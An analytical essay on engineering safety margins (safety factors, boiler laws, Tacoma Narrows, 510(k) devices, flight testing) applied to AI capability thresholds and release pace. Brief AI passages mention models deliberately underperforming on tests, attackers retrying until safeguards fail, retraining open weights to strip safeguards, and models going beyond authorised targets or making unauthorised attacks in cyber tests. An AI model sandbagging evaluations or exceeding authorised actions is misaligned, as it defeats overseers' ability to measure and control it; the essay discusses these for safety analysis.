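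The safety factor allows for loads higher than expected, materials worse than expected, mistakes in the theory of how the structure fails, human error, and ways of failing that nobody has thought of. An engineer who doesn't know why iron breaks can still measure the load at which it breaks and stay well below it. But engineers usually set a factor against only one kind of failure, so a part may need one factor against bending out of shape and another against fatigue, the damage that repeated loading causes.

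Toxicologists divide by safety factors rather than multiply. They start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a hundredth of the animal dose (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007, *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*). This rule assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one.

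### Two structures with the same factor

A safety factor leaves out how much capacity and load vary. Suppose that a type of structure has an average capacity of 300 and an average load of 150, so the factor is 2. The margin, capacity minus load, averages 150. If capacity and load vary independently, the reliability index β is the average margin divided by the margin's standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies):

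β = (μ_C − μ_L) / √(σ_C² + σ_L²),

where μ_C and μ_L are the averages of capacity and load, and σ_C and σ_L are their standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 30, the index is about 3.5. If capacity and load also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability of failure is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the standard deviations are 60 for capacity and 45 for load, the index is 2 and the probability is about 0.02. The second structure fails roughly a hundred times as often as the first, with the same safety factor. To match the first, it would need an average capacity of about 415, which is a factor of nearly 2.8.

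The index has its own weakness, because failures come from the extreme ends of the distributions, where engineers have the least data. Hansson points out that tests of a material often cannot distinguish between two distributions that agree near the middle but differ enormously at the ends. An engineer who knew the averages and standard deviations for the first structure, but not the shape of the distributions, could guarantee only that its probability of failure was no more than 1/(1 + β²), or about 0.07. Real materials are rarely that bad, but the figure of 0.0002 still depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions.

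### Whether probabilities should replace the factor

Some engineers want to drop safety factors and design directly for an acceptable probability of failure. This is attractive because a uniform factor of 2 may waste material on one of the two structures above and leave the other too weak. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, says the probabilistic approach should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but acknowledges that practising engineers still add other safeguards, such as designing for robustness.

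Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors remain indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. The reason, given in Hansson's earlier paper, is that a calculation cannot easily include the chance that it is itself wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst who calculates that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out would then lead to disaster.

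The example makes a persuasive case about lifeboats, but it does not help anyone choose between a safety factor of 2 and one of 3. Clausen and Cantwell think such numbers come largely from practice, as with the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. But practice is a poor guide here because most structures never collapse, so engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength their structures have, as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes. Using probabilities does not solve the problem either. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* warns that two about equally justifiable probabilistic codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

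Doorn and Hansson therefore recommend using both methods, with probabilities mainly to set priorities and judge how much a safety measure helps. This seems right, although neither method deals well with gross errors in design or construction. Thorburn and MacArthur consider such errors the greatest risk to the public, and fear that too much attention to safety factors disguises that risk.

### Boilers that exploded despite their safety valves

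James Watt's steam engines worked at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers went ahead with higher pressures. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) describes the explosions that followed on steamboats and in factories. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

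Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded explosions of stationary boilers in Britain rose from 2 in the first decade of the century to 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. Deaths rose from 3 to 209 and then 710. The early records are incomplete, and Britain had far more boilers by the 1860s, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than engine horsepower.

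Engineers had tried to prevent boiler explosions with safety valves, which let out steam when the pressure became too high, and lead plugs, which melted when the boiler became too hot. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames both the poor understanding of boilers and the designers' assumption that operators would be careful and competent. Workers commonly put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. Bartrip cites a factory inspector who knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

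Even an untouched valve limited only the load on a boiler, and the boiler's capacity to bear that load could also fall. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that steamboats mostly exploded at or near docks. A stopped boat kept making steam, but its water pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped too. The water level fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal.

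Between 1831 and 1836, government-funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also disproved the theory that an explosive gas caused boiler explosions, which a jury still believed in 1866. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report.

### Two steamboat laws

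In 1838 the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required steamboat boilers to be inspected every six months. Inspectors had to state whether a boiler was sound and fit for use, but the act did not tell them how to decide. The boat's owner paid them five dollars for each inspection. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions or deaths.

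Disasters continued. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the eight months before Congress acted again. That figure is hard to reconcile with Langlois and colleagues' data, which imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, although the larger count also covers other waters.

The U.S. Congress's amending act of 1852 required inspectors to fill each boiler with water every year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size and good iron had a working limit of 110 psi and was tested at 165 psi. Weaker boilers had lower limits. The act also required boats to have a supply of water to the boilers whether or not they were moving, and it allowed inspectors to put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. The test showed only that the boiler could withstand at least 1.5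 times its working limit on the day, so this ratio was not quite a safety factor.

Averaging the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues calculated for the western rivers gives these figures:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Travel on these rivers grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so the death toll could rise even as each mile became safer. Most of the fall in the explosion rate came before the 1852 law, but in their statistical model, explosions after 1852 were still about 65 per cent lower than the existing trend and changes in the fleet would predict. The effect disappeared when they moved the assumed date of the change to 1848 or 1850, which supports the view that the law made a difference.

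Which part of the law saved lives is less clear. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the water-pressure test, but the law also licensed engineers, and around the same time boat owners were adopting glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and pumps that worked while the boat was docked. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) treats one new device the government introduced, the Evans patent safety guard, as a failure. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have saved more lives than regulation, and they point to an 1849 report that reprinted much of the Franklin Institute's work in 10,000 copies. The timing fits, but they have no measure of whether boiler operators learned from it.

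### Inspection, rules and better metal

The 1852 law did not prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 workers repaired a boiler on the *Sultana* by riveting a thin patch over a damaged section. The boiler exploded a few days later, probably killing more than 1,500 people. The next year a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began selling boiler insurance, but only to owners who let it inspect their boilers regularly. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, calls this a major step forward.

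Inspections could miss hidden defects, however. In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, destroying the factory and killing 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December, and the investigation attributed the explosion to a hidden defect. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States that year and 14 in Britain. She credits Britain's record to the enforcement of higher standards. Yet Bartrip finds that the British state never set up regular inspection of factory boilers, so government inspectors cannot explain that record.

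After the Grover factory explosion and another in 1906, Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first national code in 1914, and most of the United States and Canada later wrote it into law. The code defined the maximum allowable working pressure, limited cast-iron headers to 160 psi, and set minimums for the distance between rows of rivets and the capacity of relief valves. ASME later lowered the code's design factor as materials and methods improved. But new knowledge can also require a larger factor. Clausen and Cantwell note that toxicologists would need one if they learned that people were much more sensitive to a substance than rats are.

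Good, cheap steel became available from about 1860, but American boiler accidents kept rising for decades, no doubt partly because there were more boilers. Welding later eliminated rivet holes, where stress concentrates and corrosion can start. From the 1940s, inspectors could use dyes, and later ultrasound, to find cracks that the eye would miss. Thomson credits all of these changes, along with better operation, for making boilers safer, but has no figures that separate their effects. The two steamboat laws still provide the clearest comparison, which suggests that inspection does little unless inspectors have a definite standard to apply.

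By about 1970, boiler explosions in the United States had almost ceased, although typical pressures had risen from at most 150 psi to about 2,400 psi in modern power stations. Thomson attributes most of the improvement to learning from mistakes. A. A. Griffith published an equation for the growth of cracks in 1921, but decades passed before engineers used it widely. Engineers learned how boilers generate steam before explosions fell sharply, but they made boilers much safer well before they could calculate when a crack would break one. This complicates Leveson's view that accidents fall when scientific understanding catches up.

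Engineers could not prove from experience that a particular vessel was sound. In 1966 engineers at Cockenzie power station in Scotland were testing a steel drum with walls 14 cm thick. It had already survived six tests, including four at about 4,100 psi, one and a half times its normal operating pressure. In the seventh test it broke at a lower pressure, about 3,980 psi. Inspectors had missed a crack 9 cm deep that had been there since manufacture. Nobody was seriously hurt, because the engineers had used water, which barely compresses and so loses its pressure as soon as the metal gives way. Steam would have thrown pieces of the drum a long way.

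### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson used the history of boilers to warn people who write software for dangerous machines. Computer hardware, like the steam engine, had improved faster than anyone's understanding of the part most likely to fail. Designers again trusted safety features that did not match the causes of accidents. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software, and restored hardware protection only after a series of massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

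Leveson recommended starting with simple programs and making them more complex only as engineers gain experience. A Canadian nuclear plant had a computerised shutdown system of about 6,000 lines, short enough for engineers to verify with mathematical methods as well as ordinary tests. The system planned for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines and combined control with shutdown, and Leveson believed mathematical methods could not verify it.

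The comparison is weakest for the safety factor. A boilermaker can thicken a plate to gain some protection against bad iron, excess pressure and errors in the theory, but a programmer has no comparable margin to add. Some aircraft makers tried the nearest equivalent, which was to have separate teams write the same program and choose between the programs' outputs by voting. Engineers had developed voting for hardware, whose parts fail at random, whereas software fails because of design mistakes. Several experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Developers who use one AI model to check another face the same problem if both learned from similar data.

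Her remedy also assumes that someone writes the program and can keep it simple. The developer of an AI model can limit what the model can access but cannot shorten it to 6,000 lines.

### Margins for AI

AI developers' safety frameworks commonly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Setting a threshold below the level the developer believes is dangerous leaves a margin in case its tests underestimate the model or the model improves between tests. That margin can be a safety factor only if someone can measure load and capacity on the same scale.

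A boiler's safety factor is the ratio of its bursting pressure to its working pressure, and it is the same in any unit of pressure. The ratio between two test scores, however, depends on how the scores are expressed. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60 per cent on a test of hazardous biological knowledge and believes that 80 per cent would be dangerous. The ratio is 1.33. If the same scores are expressed as the odds of a correct answer, they become 1.5 and 4, and the ratio is 2.67. The model and the danger have not changed, so neither ratio measures how safe the developer is.

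A threshold can still be useful without a meaningful ratio, provided that a model with a lower score is never more dangerous, much as toxicologists assume that a lower dose is never more harmful. This assumption fails if a model deliberately performs worse during tests, or if the test omits the ability that matters. A developer could also measure the margin in training computation, which has a true zero. If it tests a model after every doubling of training computation, it must set the threshold at least one doubling's worth of progress below the danger. This works only if ability grows fairly steadily with computation, because one sudden jump could use up the whole margin.

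Adversaries make the problem worse because, unlike steam in a boiler, they can look for the weakest point and keep trying until a request gets past a model's safeguards. Average load is a poor guide to the risk when an attacker chooses the load. Suppose each attempt has the same 0.0002 chance of success as the sturdier structure above had of failing. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 86 per cent. A real attacker learns from failed attempts and would probably do better.

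Effort is a better scale. If skilled testers need 100 hours to defeat a safeguard and the likely attackers will spend no more than 10, the developer has a safety factor of 10, with load and capacity both measured in hours. This may be the most useful form of safety factor for AI misuse, but it can shrink suddenly when an attacker publishes a working method, because the next attacker may need only minutes. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then block the method, much as the 1852 law let inspectors put a safety valve out of the crew's reach. But if the weights are open, users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

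## Small changes to proven designs

A boilermaker who could not calculate how thick a plate should be could still copy a boiler that had run safely for years and change one feature. In this practice, called incremental variation, each new design differs only a little from one that has worked, so the old design's record remains evidence about the new one. That record is weak evidence if a small change can transform how the design behaves. The practice also takes time, since a design has no record until people have used it.

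### Durand and Lesley's propellers

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes a more systematic version called parameter variation. An engineer repeatedly changes the features that define a device, or the conditions in which it runs, and measures its performance each time. Vincenti's main example is the aircraft propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. Theories of the time explained roughly how a propeller produces thrust, but they were not accurate enough to help a designer choose one.

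Durand and Lesley began with 48 model propellers. They combined three values of the pitch ratio, which describes how steeply the blades are set, with two versions of each of four other features, such as the width of the blade. They ran every model in a wind tunnel and measured its thrust and the power it absorbed. To apply the results to full-size propellers, they used the ratio

V/(nD),

where V is the aircraft's forward speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. Two propellers of the same shape have nearly the same efficiency when this ratio is the same, whatever their size. A designer could therefore look up a shape between two that Durand and Lesley had tested and expect a performance between theirs.

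The measurements replaced a theory of propellers, but engineers still needed a theory of similarity to apply results from a small model to a large propeller. That theory holds only when the air does not compress much. When the blade tips approach the speed of sound, the air compresses substantially, and efficiency falls in a way that does not show up in tests at lower speeds.

### Bridges that failed about thirty years apart

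In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, Sibly and Walker (1977) noticed that major bridge failures came about thirty years apart. The Dee Bridge in England failed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in Canada in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States in 1940. In 1970, steel box-girder bridges at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne collapsed during construction.

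Their explanation is that engineers take great care over the first bridges of a new type. Later designers, encouraged by each success, make the type longer, lighter or slimmer and forget the assumptions behind the original method. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges determines whether a new one stands.

Five dates are weak evidence for a thirty-year cycle, especially since the gaps depend on which accidents are included. The sequence omits the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, for example, which collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. The account of how the failures came about is more convincing than the interval, and Tacoma Narrows supports it well.

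Suspension bridges have a stiff structure along the deck, made of trusses or girders, to stop it bending. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, had helped to develop a theory showing that the weight of a long bridge's cables and deck already provides much of its stiffness. Designers could therefore save steel by making the deck slimmer:

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (m) | Span divided by depth of deck stiffening |
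|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 488 | 40 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 1,280 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 701 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Washington | 1940 | 853 | 350 |

The last step was not especially small, but a designer who looked only at the span would have missed it, because the Golden Gate Bridge was already much longer.

Moisseiff's theory dealt correctly with wind as a steady sideways push. It left out the way a moving deck changes the flow of air around itself. In a simplified model, the angle θ through which the deck twists follows

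Iθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0,

where U is the wind speed, I is the deck's resistance to being set in rotation, and k is its stiffness. The term c represents friction in the structure, which drains energy from the motion, and a measures how strongly the wind feeds energy in. If U is below c/a, any twisting dies away. If U is above c/a, it grows until something breaks. Earlier decks were so heavy, deep or wide that this critical speed lay above any wind they were likely to meet. As decks became slimmer and lighter the critical speed fell, but nobody could see the change until it came within the range of ordinary winds. The Tacoma deck twisted itself apart on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 68 km/h, four months after the bridge opened.

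Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the Tacoma plans for a federal lender in 1938, came close to catching the problem without the theory. He noticed that the span was 72 times the width of the deck, compared with 47 times at the Golden Gate. He suggested widening the deck from about 12 m to 16 m because the proportions lay outside existing experience, but the bridge's owners kept the narrow design. They might also have learned from the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which moved noticeably in the wind, but it opened in April 1939, five months after construction began at Tacoma.

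### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

American law lets manufacturers sell many kinds of medical device as variations on existing ones. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests can often show this without a clinical trial.

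This saves patients from waiting years for a slightly better syringe. But each new device can serve as the predicate for the next, and the last device in such a chain may not be equivalent to the first. If each device is 5 per cent larger than its predicate, the twentieth successor is about 2.7 times the size of the original. The predicate may also have a poor record or hardly any record.

Both problems affected the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The ASR's cup was shallow, and in some patients the ball rubbed against its rim and shed particles of cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue.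 By the time DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, about 13 per cent of patients in a British registry had needed another operation within five years.

In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine advised replacing the 510(k) route, because comparing a device with earlier ones does not establish that it is safe. A narrower remedy would be to compare each new device with the most recent one that has good clinical evidence, even if others came in between. Condron made a similar comparison at Tacoma.

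### Scaling laws and particular abilities

AI researchers use parameter variation too. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models while varying the number of weights, the amount of text, the computing power and the shape of the network. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. For each piece, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L followed a simple rule, called a scaling law:

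L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. Shape hardly mattered within wide limits, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

Scaling laws have held over a wider range than most engineering rules of thumb, and they are good evidence that average error changes continuously with scale. But they are curves fitted to measurements. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that their slopes differ between experimental settings and advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model.

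The average is also a poor guide to any particular ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. One reason is that many tasks succeed only if every step does. If a model completes each step of a 32-step task independently with a probability of 0.90, it will finish the whole task about 3 per cent of the time. A modest improvement at each step, to 0.99, raises the completion rate to about 72 per cent.

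### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on the hardest network AISI had built. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the network to resist for much longer.

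The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. The test therefore does not establish that the older model was incapable of the task, but it does show that, under AISI's conditions, a developer could not have predicted the newer model's performance from the older model's.

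Other tests of the same two models make the change look more gradual. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 realistic security challenges (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). Neither solved any in the hardest group, and their scores for evading detection were almost the same, at 51 and 52 per cent. How large a change looks also depends on the scoring. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier AISI network with 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, but its average was only 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

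Graded scores are therefore better for spotting a trend and might have given some warning of the later success. But the harm from a cyberattack often depends on whether it succeeds, so the pass-or-fail result is not just an artefact of scoring. Tacoma Narrows was similar, because the critical wind speed fell gradually while the outcome changed suddenly.

A new version of a model can also behave better than earlier versions on one kind of task and worse on another. On OpenAI's test of models facing difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

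### How fast the steps are coming

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could not learn from the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge because the two projects overlapped. AI developers face the same difficulty if new models arrive before anyone has learned much about the old ones. AISI needed five months to build and secure its hardest network, but it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only about four months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had also lowered its estimated doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, from 8 months to 4.7. That change raises the implied growth in task length from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold.

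METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published two estimates of the pace in November 2026. For the first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

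Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) suggests another cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time increase a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a single jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. The cause matters for incremental variation because a one-time increase shortens the time for learning only once, but if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, that time could keep getting shorter.

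The second estimate concerns pretraining loss, measured after a model has learned from text but before later training shapes its behaviour. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, using its own code that it had kept out of training. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law does not rule out such a change, because it relates loss to computing power and does not predict how quickly a company will acquire more or find better methods.

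The steep line is based on a few recent models and a small sample of code. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up by applying the accumulated research all at once. This is plausible, and if true, the sevenfold figure would be a poor guide to the future, but people who had to judge the new models by the old ones would still have faced just as large a step.

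Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two overall capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output to work on a problem.

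### Are frequent releases small steps?

Developers could answer that they already practise incremental variation, since they release new models every few weeks or months and each is only slightly better than the last. A capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, supports this. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the record score rose from 147.1 to 158.6 in seven steps, none larger than 3 points, which is about the uncertainty in a single score. Users also find faults in each version that the developer can correct in the next. If developers instead saved up a year of improvements, people would have to adapt to all of them at once.

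This is a good argument for frequent releases over rare ones, but it doesn't show that the steps are small in the respects that matter. An overall index, like the span of a suspension bridge, can change little while a more dangerous property changes a lot. The eight scores also span a total rise of more than 11 points in eleven months. Each release may be close to its predecessor and still far from any model whose long-term effects people have had time to observe.

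Developers could test for continuity by using only earlier models to predict each new model's results on specific dangerous tasks before running the tests. If the results usually fell within the stated margins, one model's record would be real evidence about the next. AISI could also give GPT-5.6 Sol a larger budget on the hardest network and record how far it gets. Steady partial progress would suggest that the jump came mostly from pass-or-fail scoring, while early failure would suggest a real discontinuity.

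Settling the dispute about pace will require later data. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again, and if Anthropic had a one-time increase in pace, its progress should settle at the new rate. Continued acceleration at both companies would favour METR's view that AI is speeding up the research. Whether releases leave enough time for learning also depends on how long people take to discover each model's serious faults. If people usually find these faults only after the developer has built a successor, frequent releases protect much less than the small steps in the index suggest.

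## Stepwise expansion of limits in flight testing

A flight-test team takes the same aircraft, step by step, into conditions where it has never flown, whereas incremental variation moves from one design to the next. The team is trying to find the edge of the flight envelope, the set of speeds, altitudes, loads and other conditions in which the aircraft can fly safely. Before the first flight, engineers know the envelope only from calculations, wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft.

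Flight test teams explore an aircraft's limits using the build-up approach. They begin where prediction and experience agree, change one condition at a time, compare each result with the prediction, and stop when the two diverge. A US Navy manual, quoted in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), describes this as "proceeding from the known to the unknown in an incremental, methodical pattern".

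Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a surprise. Comparing results with predictions matters even when nothing breaks, because a surprise means that the engineers have misunderstood the aircraft. If something feels wrong at a new speed, the pilot can usually return to a slower one that was safe. This limits the risk of each step, provided that trouble develops slowly enough for the pilot to react.

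### Flutter and the limits of extrapolation

Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a wing or tail, much as the wind did at Tacoma Narrows. It often ends in structural failure. Engineers have known of it since a British bomber suffered it in 1916, as Kehoe (1995) recounts in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*. Whether it starts depends largely on the dynamic pressure,

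q = ½ρV²,

where ρ is the density of the air and V is the aircraft's speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the dynamic pressure, while climbing into thinner air reduces it. Test teams therefore arrange their test points in order of rising dynamic pressure and Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound).

At each point they shake the aircraft, for example with a small moving vane on the wingtip, and measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping ratio is ζ, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before, so with 5 per cent damping each swing is about 73 per cent as large as the last. At zero damping the vibration never fades, and below zero it grows.

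The figures below are invented. They describe two modes, or natural patterns of vibration, of an aircraft flying near sea level.

| Speed (m/s) | Dynamic pressure (kPa) | Damping of mode A (%) | Damping of mode B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 8 | 6.1 |
| 110 | 7.4 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 120 | 8.8 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 130 | 10.4 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 140 | 12.0 | 4 | −2 |

At 130 m/s the team would worry about mode A. Its damping has fallen by one percentage point for every 10 m/s, so a straight-line projection reaches zero, where flutter begins, at 180 m/s, and the team can plan to stop well below that speed. Mode B's damping has hardly changed. If it kept falling at its latest rate, flutter would not begin until 720 m/s, about twice the speed of sound. The team goes on to 140 m/s, and mode B starts to flutter on the way. At a damping of minus 2 per cent, each swing is 13 per cent larger than the last, so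 a wing that vibrates five times a second would be moving about 23 times as far after five seconds.

When engineers tested a KC-135 tanker with new wingtips, the damping fell gradually and they stopped in time. An F-16 with a particular load of missiles and fuel tanks could fly safely to zero damping because its vibration stayed small, and a straight-line extrapolation had closely predicted the speed at which damping would reach zero. But Kehoe doubts that the same methods would catch a sudden drop in damping. He considers the acceleration from one test point to the next the most critical part of the test, because engineers measure damping only at the test points. In between, they watch the sensor traces and rely on experience.

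A test can also miss flutter if it doesn't shake the aircraft hard enough. In one test in the 1950s, sharp rudder movements produced no flutter, but small rockets fixed to the aircraft triggered it at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, passed a test that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently.

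For the last, fastest test points, *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2003) recommends relying heavily on prediction methods that use flight data. Engineers can also test on a smaller scale. NASA Tech Briefs describes how NASA mounted a small experimental wing under an F-15B, which let engineers study flutter on that wing instead of on the aircraft's own wings.

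### The X-2 in 1956

The X-2 was an American rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft and released. Over successive flights, the Air Force pilot Pete Everest raised its top speed from Mach 1.4 to Mach 2.87. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, asked the pilots to make small control movements during these flights so that the engineers could calculate how stable the aircraft was. *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane* (Day and Reisert, 1959) reports that these measurements went no further than Mach 2.4. The engineers extrapolated for higher speeds, so although the X-2 was still getting faster in steps, nobody was checking its stability against the predictions any more.

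The extrapolations nevertheless showed clearly that turning at high speed was dangerous. Even the most pessimistic one showed stable flight between Mach 2.7 and 3.2 if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, stayed near 2 degrees. Above about 4 degrees, the simulated aircraft went out of control. A pilot has to increase this angle to turn, so the engineers told the pilots to slow to Mach 2.4 before turning.

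On 27 September 1956 Captain Mel Apt, who had never flown a rocket plane before, reached Mach 3.2. According to ETHW's *At the High Speed Flight Station*, a first-hand account, the plan had been Mach 2.8, but the engine burned 15 seconds longer than expected. Apt began to turn almost at once. He was further than planned from the dry lake where he had to land, and slowing down before turning would have taken him further still.

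As the angle of attack rose to about 5 degrees, the tail lost much of its power to keep the nose pointing forwards. Apt used the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, to stop the aircraft rolling to the left, but they also swung the nose sideways more strongly than the tail could straighten it. This sideways motion rolled the aircraft harder than the ailerons could resist. The X-2 tumbled about all three axes, and Apt was killed.

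The X-2 had been stable at Mach 3.2 with a low angle of attack, and pilots had turned it safely at lower speeds. High speed and a high angle were dangerous only together. A team that varies one condition at a time can easily miss such a combination, although theory had predicted this one before it occurred in flight. The theory was not exact, however. Wind-tunnel data from after the crash implied that the aircraft should have become unstable above Mach 3.1 even at a low angle, but Apt kept control for about 20 seconds longer.

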